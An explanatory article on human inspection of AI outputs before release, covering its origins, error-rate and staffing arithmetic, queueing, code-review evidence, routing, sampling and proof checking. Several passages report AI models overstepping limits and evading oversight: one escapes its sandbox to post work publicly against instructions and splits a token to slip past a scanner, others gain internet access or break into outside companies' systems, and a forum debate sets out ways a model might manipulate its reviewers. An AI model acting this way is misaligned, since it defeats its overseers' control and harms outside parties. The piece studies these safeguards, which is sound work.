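# Human inspection of AI outputs before release: trained reviewers, their scarcity and their reliability

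## What inspection before release is, and where the idea comes from

Inspection before release is a safeguard for powerful AI systems. Trained reviewers read all of a system's output, or a chosen part of it, and the recipient, the researcher who asked for it, receives it only after they have cleared it. Reviewers look for plain mistakes, such as a wrong quantity in a laboratory protocol, and for outputs that would do harm if someone acted on them, such as code with a hidden back door or a passage written to manipulate its reader.

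The method is meant for a system that its builders want to use but do not fully trust. It does not require understanding how the system works inside, but it does assume that a careful person examining an output can tell, often enough, whether it is safe to use. Most of the debate about inspection is about that assumption.

### One output, from request to release

Suppose a chemist at an AI company asks an unreleased model how to make a new battery electrolyte. The model writes four pages of instructions and a short program for analysing the results. Normally, she would see the answer on her screen as the model wrote it. With inspection before release, the answer goes into a store she cannot open, along with her request and a record of which model wrote it.

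Software screens the output first. Simple checks look for excessive length, hidden characters, and words that don't belong in a chemistry protocol. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) estimates whether the instructions could help someone make a weapon. Some outputs are machine-checkable, meaning a simple trusted program can verify that they are correct. The standard example is a formal proof, where the program does the tedious part of the reviewers' work. The screen can reject an output or move it up the queue, but in the strict form of the procedure only a person can release it.

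The reviewers then read the output. The electrolyte would need someone who knows chemistry and someone who can read code. When two or more people judge the same output, they do so without seeing each other's verdicts, so that one doesn't influence another. This is called independent reading. Each reviewer may release the output, withhold it, or escalate it to specialists with more time. A reviewer who cannot follow a page should escalate it. The organisation also has to decide beforehand what happens when verdicts differ. If a single objection is enough to stop an output, the reviewers will stop more bad outputs but also more harmless ones.

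The last part is a log, which records the output, the verdict, the reasons for it, who read the output and for how long. If someone finds a fault in the electrolyte recipe months later, investigators can go back to the people who passed it and check what they saw. The log also holds the results of planted test items, which are known bad outputs that the organisation mixes into the normal flow to measure whether reviewers catch them. No output can leave the store without approval, even if the chemist has to wait for the only qualified reviewer to return from holiday.

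### How it differs from rating, monitoring and testing

AI companies already pay many people to read outputs, but most of these readers rate answers for training. They score an answer or pick the better of two, and the company uses the ratings to adjust the model. Nobody is waiting to act on the answer being rated, so one careless rating among a hundred thousand does little damage, while one careless release can do a great deal. Combining the two jobs also works badly, because a company that trained its model on its release reviewers' verdicts would reward any output that gets past them, even a harmful one.

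Automated monitoring is closer to inspection. Software watches the model at work, and people step in when it raises an alarm. This is fast and can cover nearly everything, but the alarm often comes after the output is already out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and staff set it a public benchmark about training a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to cut it off from the outside, and then uploaded its work. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other participants had already seen and used the method, and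 six successive record entries cite it.

The leak was harmless, since it revealed only a better training recipe, but nobody could take it back. Holding outputs for inspection before release is meant to prevent irreversible leaks, but it would not have stopped this one, because the model bypassed the barrier and reviewers can read only the outputs that reach them.

The same model's behavior showed a weakness in judging actions one at a time. A scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never had the whole string to detect. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. A human reviewer who sees single outputs without their history can miss the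 same problem. OpenAI's remedy was a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. This leaves the decision to the person who wants the job finished, whereas inspection gives it to someone else.

Testing before launch means judging a model from a sample of its behaviour under test conditions, while inspection means judging a single output in actual use. Testing cannot replace inspection, as the case of the long-running model shows. Its misbehaviour appeared during limited internal use, after OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed it. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored access with closer monitoring.

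### Where the idea comes from

In an early scholarly treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked how people might control an Oracle AI, a machine that only answers questions, if it were far more intelligent than they were. They analysed and criticised various methods of control, and found that even this restricted machine presents considerable challenges.

People can confine such a machine further by limiting the answers it may give. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice among sixteen options carries four, and a page of English prose carries two or three thousand, at the usual rough estimate of one bit per letter. A system that can only pick one option in sixteen has almost no room to hide a message or argue a case. People can also ask for answers they can check, since some problems are hard to solve but easy to verify. Finding the two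 prime factors of a very large number may take enormous effort, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them together.

Both devices have limited use. The chemist's request for an electrolyte can't be posed as a multiple-choice question, and the only complete check on her recipe is to make it. The restrictions protect people best where the machine is least useful to them, and people still have to read and check anything longer or more open-ended. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous.

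Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a harsher view. He had earlier played the machine in the AI-box games, role-plays in which an AI tries to talk a human guard into letting it out. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online chat, he considered an untrustworthy superintelligence that writes explanations of an advanced design for human readers. He expected it to do more than convince them of falsehoods, and thought it could manipulate them directly in ways he would not understand even if someone told him afterwards what had happened.

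A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI risk is a major topic, broke this objection down by asking what each kind of manipulation would need in order to work. Blackmail and bribery need a known target, so the machine should have no information about who will read its messages. Recruiting a reader to a political cause probably takes more than five paragraphs, so outputs should have a length limit, and readers should stop and raise a flag as soon as a text goes off topic. Several people should read each text independently. The organisation should sometimes insert dangerous-looking messages to check that readers are paying attention, and should tell them that it does so. Subliminal effects might depend on page layout or exact wording, so the commenter suggested randomly varying fonts and spacing and having simple software substitute synonyms, or translate the text into another language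 and back. A machine might also spread its manipulation over many messages, which would be harder if no copy of it had access to how many messages a given reader had already seen.

A second commenter doubted that any of this addressed the real danger. The machine's advice could do harm through its concepts and background assumptions, where a reader would not think to look, even if it contained no false statement that somebody could test. The first commenter proposed accepting only advice that people could test safely, which might still put a careful group years ahead of its competitors. That restriction rules out much of the advice people would want from such a machine.

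The two then argued about odds. The proposer put the chance that the precautions would fail somewhere in the tens of percent, and thought them well worth having for anyone who otherwise gave humanity less than one chance in ten. The sceptic replied that, if Yudkowsky's picture was right, even a container with an 80 percent chance of immediate disaster would count as an achievement. Both more or less admitted they were guessing. They disagree about how far the machine's ability exceeds that of its readers. Each extra independent reader is another chance to notice a problem, unless the machine can model any human reader well enough to steer them, in which case adding readers helps little. Nobody can settle that for a superintelligence that does not exist, but people can test it on the systems that laboratories have now.

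Several of the proposal's defences against manipulation also make ordinary mistakes harder to find, a problem the thread did not discuss. Swapping synonyms into a chemical protocol, or translating it into another language and back, may introduce the kind of errors reviewers are meant to catch. The commenter also suggested showing some readers only every fourth paragraph. Those readers may well notice an out-of-place political manifesto, but they could not follow a proof. An organisation that wants to guard against both manipulation and mistakes would need some reviewers who see fragments and others who see the whole original text.

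In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, supposed that researchers had more or less succeeded in making AI systems do what people intend. He worried that competition would still push companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to hand their decisions to machines that think faster and cost less to manage. He proposed what he called a leash, which would require the AI to get a human's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. Clicking "Okay" would not count, because the person would have to understand the reasons for the action, including its costs and benefits. The AI might have to teach them the background first and then quiz them.

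Inspection can borrow the quiz from Schulman's scheme, because a reviewer who cannot answer questions about a text has not inspected it, however long it was open on the screen. The rest of the scheme transfers less well. The model enforces the limit on itself and also supplies the lesson that the human relies on to judge, which is reasonable if the model is basically well-behaved but useless if it isn't. For inspection, someone other than the system being inspected would have to write the quiz.

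Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. Approval slows things down, so there would be constant pressure to drop it. He thought the worse problem was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI from doing work it ought to be allowed to do. He compared this to the New York subway, where trains still carry conductors because their union lobbied for it. The first worry applies fully to inspection. The LessWrong commenter had predicted much the same, that companies would readily accept length limits but would be hard to persuade to add a second reader, which is an added expense with no visible benefit.

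### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Three rates together describe how often inspection fails. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty or dangerous. The catch rate is the share of those bad outputs that reviewers flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that reviewers flag.

If 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad, the base rate is 0.1 percent. Reviewers with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would catch 7 of the bad outputs and miss 3. They would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

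| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All outputs | about 507 | about 9,493 | 10,000 |

Of the 507 or so flagged outputs, only 7 are flagged correctly, or about one in 72. Somebody has to look at all of them again and will find nothing wrong in the great majority. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are false. A perfect catch rate would raise the number of correct flags only from 7 to 10, against the same 500 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent helps more, because it leaves about 100 false flags and makes roughly one flag in 15 correct.

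A single accuracy figure does not show any of this, since someone who released every output unread would be right 99.9 percent of the time and catch nothing. The catch rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because someone who flagged every output would catch every bad one but bring all work to a halt. To judge how much danger remains, an organisation also needs some idea of the base rate. In the example, inspection lowers the share of bad outputs among those in use from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the 3 missed outputs can do. If they are clumsy paragraphs, they are a nuisance, but if they are working back doors in the company's security software, three may be as bad as ten.

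### What laboratories do now

No laboratory has said publicly that it has people read all of its models' outputs, and nothing in the public record suggests that any does. OpenAI has described its internal arrangements in some detail. Software examines nearly everything, and people examine what the software picks out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Before employees may use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.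 Monitors cover all internal uses in which the model has tools, meaning it can run programs or operate other software as well as write text. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same publication, classifiers and automated review block outputs that may involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an unauthorised operation.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before a "human response": activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal numerical states), an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An earlier account in SecurityBrief New Zealand of the company's monitor for internal coding work describes a similar process. The monitor saw whole conversations, including the model's written reasoning, and passed only those that looked problematic to humans.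 OpenAI defended this partly on privacy grounds, because it keeps people from reading their colleagues' work without cause. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic went unmonitored. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes, which is quick for an investigation but too late to stop anything the model had already sent.

The company can also stop a model in the middle of its work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, frontier research models stop too. An inspection queue needs the same rule, so that nothing goes out when the reviewers are missing. Unlike inspection before release, though, Control Room lets output through until someone or something decides to stop it.

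Reviewers in such a chain can catch only what the software flags. If the software flags 80 percent of dangerous outputs and reviewers recognise 90 percent of those, the chain catches 72 percent, and no human sees the 20 percent that the software missed. On September 20, 2026, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), however, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI's own report showed its monitoring had not flagged what they were doing.

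AI laboratories sometimes run models with safeguards turned off. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He suggested that this may have contributed to some recent incidents, which he did not name. Gioino quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. These were evaluations, in which a developer may have a reason to see what a model does unrestrained, so they are weak evidence of how either company ordinarily works. But they show that a model's outputs can reach the outside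 world from inside a laboratory without any check by software or a person.

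## Working out how many reviewers are needed

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many outputs arrive in a day, how long each takes to read, how many people read each one, and how many hours a day a person can read carefully. Suppose a laboratory's models produce 10,000 outputs a day and each takes 15 minutes to read. Reading them all once takes 2,500 hours. A reviewer might manage five productive hours in a working day, enough for 20 outputs, with the rest going to breaks, training, log entries and arguments over hard cases. The laboratory therefore needs 500 reviewers, or 1,000 if two people read every output independently.

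Those 500 are the people working on any one day. The total staff has to be larger because models also run at weekends and reviewers take holidays. If outputs arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, single readings require about 830 reviewers and double readings about 1,660.

Checking flagged outputs takes more people. In the earlier example, where 10 of the 10,000 outputs were bad, one reader per output produces about 507 flags a day. If specialists spend an hour on each flag, the laboratory needs another 100 specialists. If two readers check each output and either can stop it, there are about 983 flags a day and the laboratory needs nearly 200 specialists, assuming the readers make mistakes independently.

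The 15 minutes is the least certain number here. Carefully reading the chemist's four pages and short program could easily take an hour, and at an hour per output, 2,000 reviewers would be needed instead of 500. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions swamped with AI-written submissions, expresses the same arithmetic as a condition, *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewing time available. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some outputs go unread or all of them are read less carefully.

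Naito splits *L* into three kinds of work: identifying what kind of claim a sentence makes, judging it, and responding, for example by writing out the reasons for a refusal. The first is necessary because a model's sentence may report a measurement, draw an inference or offer an opinion, and each calls for a different standard. Someone reading a thermometer, by contrast, already knows that the number is a temperature. Naito expects better models to reduce only the judging, largely because people check less when errors are rare. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the split. The effect of volume can be calculated without that measurement. If a better model halves the base rate and people respond by asking it for three times as much, the laboratory in the example goes from 10 bad outputs a day to 15, and from 500 reviewers to 1,500.

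### Why queues grow

A laboratory that hires just enough reviewers for the average day will fall behind, because outputs arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to read at ten in the morning can't save that time for the rush at four. Backlogs are worst where only one person can do the reading, such as the only chemist with clearance to see a laboratory's battery research.

Let *S* be the average reading time and *T* the average time from an output's arrival to its clearance. A new output has, on average, *N* others ahead of it, counting the one on the chemist's desk, so *T* = *S*(*N* + 1). By Little's law, a standard result of queueing theory, *N* equals the arrival rate multiplied by *T*. Combining the two gives *T* = *S* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the chemist's available reading time in which she is busy.

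| Share of time busy | Outputs arriving per day | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 75 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 150 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 300 minutes |

A reviewer can read 20 outputs in a five-hour day. If the number arriving rises from 18 to 19 a day, the average delay doubles from 150 minutes to 300, a full day of her reading time. At 20 a day, the queue keeps growing. These figures assume that outputs arrive at random and that reading times vary a lot. If every output took exactly 15 minutes to read, the average delay would be shorter, but it would still nearly double, from about 83 minutes at 18 outputs a day to 158 at 19.

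This problem is much smaller when reviewers can stand in for one another. Ten interchangeable chemists, each busy 95 percent of the time, would clear an output in about 40 minutes on average. With 500 such reviewers, an output would wait only seconds before someone began reading it. Delay therefore depends on how many reviewers can read the same things, not just on the size of the staff. To keep a lone specialist's average at half an hour, the laboratory has to pay her to be idle half the time.

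Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a queue of this kind. A junior engineer's project had a single approver, a senior engineer who could look at the junior's work about once a week.

A short surge in outputs can leave even a large pool of reviewers with a backlog that lasts for weeks. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the number of the month before. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Suppose 500 reviewers can check 10,000 outputs a day and normally receive 9,500. If one day's intake jumps by the same factor, they finish that day with 15,650 outputs unread. They can clear only 500 of these each day on top of their normal intake, so they need about 31 working days to catch up.

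### What happened when programmers began writing faster

Code review is the closest thing to inspection that is already done on a large scale. At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague must read and approve it before it joins the main code. AI tools have recently multiplied the number of changes submitted for review.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from an engineering analytics company to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools. The comparison relied on firms adopting the tools at different times. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents led to 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 percent.

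The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports, from that version, a 35.7 percent rise in pull requests and a statistically borderline 13.7 percent rise in finished tasks. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer.

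In Naito's terms, both *V* and *L* went up. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into review rose by only 43.4 percent, although multiplying the two would suggest that the reviewing load had more than doubled. For much of the longer review, the change was probably back with its author for repairs. Pipeline Mag notes that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat, which suggests that drafts got worse. It also notes that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, so part of the slowdown may come from policy.

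Reviewers at these firms wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change rather than approving changes with less scrutiny, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had predicted rubber-stamping a few days earlier, withdrew the prediction but noted that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Bug reports are also a poor guide to rare, serious faults, and nobody in these firms was trying to hide anything from the reviewers. Still, the study is good evidence that overloading reviewers can cause delays before it makes them careless.

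By contrast, Naito cites research finding that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents. Those patents were also less often valid. The difference may be that quality falls when the hours per item are fixed, whereas waiting times grow when a change can wait until someone has time to review it. An inspection system should therefore not release unread outputs after a deadline or set reviewers a daily quota.

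Chen and Stratton's model, in Woodruff's account, projects that software output would grow by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. To speed up review, managers can improve the tools and ask for smaller changes, or they can just set a target for time to approval. The dashboard would show faster approvals in both cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software firm with several hundred engineers whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request merges only after approval, so such a target puts pressure on reviewers as well as writers, and approval fatigue makes reviewers more likely to approve changes without checking them carefully.

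Software that helps with reviewing has not yet shortened the queues much. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI code review thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as non-users. This is only an association, and developers with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try the tool. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar result from other data, estimating an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. At 0.25, extra AI effort adds little unless human effort grows with it.

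### Limiting the flow

The most direct way to cut the load is to ask for fewer outputs. Naito thinks it is also the only remedy that lasts when submissions keep growing, and the reason is a piece of algebra. Suppose the load grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year, while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, a fraction *a* of the original staff. If the institution begins with *s* times the capacity it needs, the load overtakes capacity at the time *t* that solves

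(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*).

The load grows exponentially and the staff grows linearly, so the load always exceeds what the staff can review eventually. An institution that starts with twice the reviewers it needs, and each year adds 15 percent of its starting number, has enough reviewers for about 4.7 years if the load grows by 30 percent a year, and for 15 months if the load doubles every year.

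Adding staff at the start does little to delay a shortage of reviewers. If the review load grows 30 percent a year and there is no later hiring, doubling the staff delays the shortage by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the shortage, and stopping growth prevents it.

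Somebody then has to decide which submissions get in. Having software judge their content would bring its mistakes into the selection, while having people do it would use up the hours that the limit was meant to save. Naito's design avoids judging content by scoring each submission on features that can be counted, such as length, number of claims and number of references. It divides each feature by the median for past submissions, ignores any that fall below the median, and multiplies the remaining ratios. A patent application at twice the median on three features scores 8, while one at ten times the median on a single feature scores 10, even if it is below the median on all the others. A cap then limits total reviewing time, for instance to 100 hours a week, and unfinished work carries over.

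Submissions above the score threshold, or beyond the submitter's allowance, require a verified person to give up some time. In the paper's illustration, a submitter waits at an office for two hours per submission, or sixteen if the score is eight times the threshold. Anyone can generate 100,000 drafts with a language model, but 100,000 such waits would take at least 200,000 hours. Naito does not recommend the scheme as it stands, because it would weigh heavily on disabled, poor and remote applicants, and offers it only as proof that the requirements can be met together.

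In the median run of a simulation, load overtook capacity in year 5 with hiring alone and in year 8 with hiring plus the limit and the score. Naito assumed the ranges for the inputs, and the three-year gain is best read as a consequence of those assumptions. No data exist on how much load the score would suppress or how soon submitters would learn to get round it, and both matter a great deal. If the effect wears off within about six years, the full design beats hiring alone in fewer than half the runs. Even when the design works, half of the demand in year 10 exceeds what reviewers can handle, compared with 82 percent under hiring alone.

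Much of this is unnecessary inside a laboratory. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit, and excludes cases such as diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls its own caseload. A laboratory controls its caseload too. It knows who its researchers are, and can give each team a weekly allowance of reviewing hours without making anyone queue. Its reviewing staff also don't have to grow at a steady rate. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study increased review labour by nearly half during the study period, apparently mostly by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it. A laboratory could do the same until it ran out of people who understand the work.

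The cap on time is worth borrowing. Because it counts the hours reviewers spend, misjudging how long an output takes to review lengthens the queue but cannot overload the reviewers. A limit on the number of outputs is weaker, since people respond by packing more into each one. The score has a worse defect for this purpose, because it measures reading time and not danger. A four-line change to a security program can do far more harm than a forty-page literature survey, but its score would put it in the ordinary queue.

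A limit per person also does not cap the total. Naito notes that in 2026 arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Most people presumably never posted more than that, so the rule did not affect them. A laboratory would do better to fix the total number of reviewing hours first and then divide them.

A hundred reviewers are enough if the laboratory cuts the 10,000 outputs to 2,000, but the researchers then go without four-fifths of the answers they wanted. The limit does give them a reason to drop the requests they care least about.

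### Sending only risky outputs to people

Under risk-based routing, software scores every output and people read only those above some level of risk. This can greatly reduce the number of outputs people must read, but the reduction depends on seemingly minor details. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in such things as whether the model saw examples or wrote out its reasoning. Measured against human coders, their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But when Yorke sent every output with an extracted score below 0.99 to a person, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9 percent to 41 percent across the set-ups.

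For a laboratory with 10,000 outputs a day, that range runs from 90 outputs to 4,100, or from 5 reviewers to 205. A manager could cut the staff by 98 percent by rewording a prompt, with no change in the model's measured accuracy. GPT-4o is an old model, and in some of the set-ups the software took the score from a point before the final answer, so the range may be unusually wide. Laboratories should measure what a threshold misses by having people read some of the outputs that fall on the safe side of it.

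A popular alternative is to send people only the cases on which several models disagree, but reviewers then miss cases where the models all give the same label and human coders give a different one. In the same experiment, this happened on 191 questions, about 21 percent of those on which all eight set-ups agreed.

Routing misses every dangerous output that the software scores as safe. It works best when the score depends on something the model cannot easily disguise, such as what the output is for. A laboratory could send every chemical protocol and every change to its security software to reviewers, however harmless each one looks, and release meeting summaries without review. This rule is crude, but it makes staffing needs predictable.

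### Reading a sample

Reading a random 5 percent of 10,000 outputs takes 125 hours a day, which requires 25 reviewers. How useful this is depends on how often a fault repeats. If reviewers recognise a fault 70 percent of the time when they read an output containing it, they have a 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 percent chance of catching each occurrence. Their chance of catching a fault at least once in *n* occurrences is 1 − (1 − 0.035)^*n*, which is 51 percent for 20 occurrences, compared with 3.5 percent for one.

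A sample can therefore catch a recurring error, such as a model regularly getting a unit conversion wrong, but it is nearly useless against a single back door. At this rate, the laboratory would have to wait for 85 occurrences of a fault to have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. Sampling helps measure a model but does little to protect the person who receives a particular output, because 95 percent of outputs go to their recipients unreviewed. By the time a reviewer notices the wrong conversion, people have probably used it several times.

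The 51 percent figure also assumes, generously, that reviewers have an independent 70 percent chance of recognising a fault each time they read it. If they instead always recognise 70 percent of the kinds of fault and never recognise the other 30 percent, the chance of catching a randomly chosen kind of fault that occurs 20 times falls to 45 percent. More repetitions can never raise it above 70 percent, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a reagent is dangerous will miss the fault however often it appears.

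Utah is testing a version of sampling in a pilot, approved by the state in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year trial that covers only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision, each looser than the last. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. Physicians then review the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

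Physicians inspect prescriptions before release only in the opening stage, which is small. Suppose they find nothing wrong in 100 prescriptions. If they catch every error, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 percent. If they catch 70 percent of errors, that limit rises to about 4 percent. With perfect checking, a clean record over all 500 patients would lower the limit to about 0.6 percent. These limits are defensible for a skin cream from a short approved list, where a mistake usually means a rash, but they would be too high for laboratory protocols or security code, where the fault that matters may occur once in ten thousand outputs.

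The staged approach also requires that the system and its task stay the same. Nolla's AI does one narrow job, so its performance on the first hundred patients is some evidence of how it will perform on the next hundred. A research model can be used for chemistry, code and legal drafting in a single afternoon, and its developer may replace it within months. A laboratory that wanted to loosen inspection in stages would have to justify each stage separately for each kind of work, and start again whenever the model changed.

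### Asking for outputs a machine can check

Mathematics offers the best way around the shortage of reviewers, since a model can write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which software can check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. OpenAI noted that the degree of verification varied between results, and some had no formal proof.

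The papers without formal proofs show how much reviewing time the proof checker saves. If there were 400 of them and a specialist needed 20 hours to go through each, a modest allowance for research mathematics, the reading would take about 8,000 hours, or more than 300 weeks of one reviewer's time. Producing the papers was quick by comparison. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and a company can run hundreds of such jobs at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

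OpenAI published the unchecked manuscripts with a warning that results without formal proofs might contain errors, leaving mathematicians at large to check them. Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4 percent, but the true error rate could be higher, since nobody can read hundreds of research papers in a day. This arrangement is tolerable in mathematics because a wrong theorem seldom hurts anyone before someone finds the mistake.

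A proof checker confirms that a formal proof establishes the statement as written in code, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. One extra condition in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far quicker than reading the proof, though the reviewer has to know the field. Correct results can also be dangerous. For example, a valid proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break would pass every check, and a laboratory would want a person to see it before its release. If the model adds an explanation in English, reviewers have to read that as well, or withhold it and release only the code.

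Checks are weaker outside mathematics. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that programs can verify software outputs and that software errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs the judgment of a qualified practitioner. Even for software, ordinary tests show only that a program works on the cases tested, so a program with a back door that opens on one particular password can pass thousands of them. A full proof that the program does what its specification requires, and nothing else, would close that gap, but somebody has to write the specification.

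Naito concedes that the argument for limiting flow would lose its force if machines could verify a growing share of outputs, which may happen at some laboratories. If half of the 10,000 daily outputs came with proofs and reviewers spent no time on them, the staff needed for a single reading would fall from 500 to 250. But only the mathematicians and some of the programmers would have less to read. Nobody can write a formal proof that an electrolyte recipe is safe to mix, so the chemist would have as many outputs to read as before.

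## Where reviewers would come from, and the comparison with guarding a dangerous facility

A laboratory that needs 500 to 1,000 reviewers has to find people who know the field well enough to notice a subtle fault, can be trusted with dangerous material, and will put up with a dull job when the same knowledge would get them a research post. Suppose a country has 2,000 chemists who would spot a wrong solvent in the electrolyte recipe, 80 percent of them would pass a security check, and 5 percent of those would take the job and stay in it. That leaves 80 candidates for all the country's laboratories. In this invented example, willingness to do the job matters most. Waiving the security check would add only 20 candidates, while making the job attractive to 10 percent instead of 5 would add 80.

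### How many qualified people there are

Most of the people who study how AI systems deceive or mislead work in AI safety, which is a small field. A rough count in 2025, which probably missed some organisations, found about 600 people working full-time on technical safety research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If the technical side kept growing at its estimated 21 percent a year, it had about 730 people in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

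The whole technical field could not fill the example laboratory's 830 posts for single readings, even if everyone in it gave up research.

Subject experts are better suited than safety researchers to much of the reading. A working chemist can find a wrong quantity in an electrolyte recipe without knowing anything about AI, while few safety researchers could tell whether the recipe is right. There are also far more chemists and programmers than safety researchers. The laboratory needs about 100 people for flagged outputs, and if all of them had to be safety researchers, one company would take about a seventh of the field. Safety researchers would be most useful on the outputs that other reviewers escalate.

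Many people want to work in AI safety. Training fellowships in the field expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. These programmes mostly prepare people for research, and someone who won such a competitive research place is unlikely to want to spend the next five years reading protocols. The rejected applicants may be a better source of reviewers, provided they know some other subject well.

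Some funders are trying to help a small number of people review more. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving noted how few researchers work on such problems when it backed Sampura Research, a new nonprofit. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Sampura has raised $6.5 million to build a combined human and AI "judge" that might, for example, call on a person when the AI part is unsure. This would save reviewers' time, but it has the usual weakness of routing by software.

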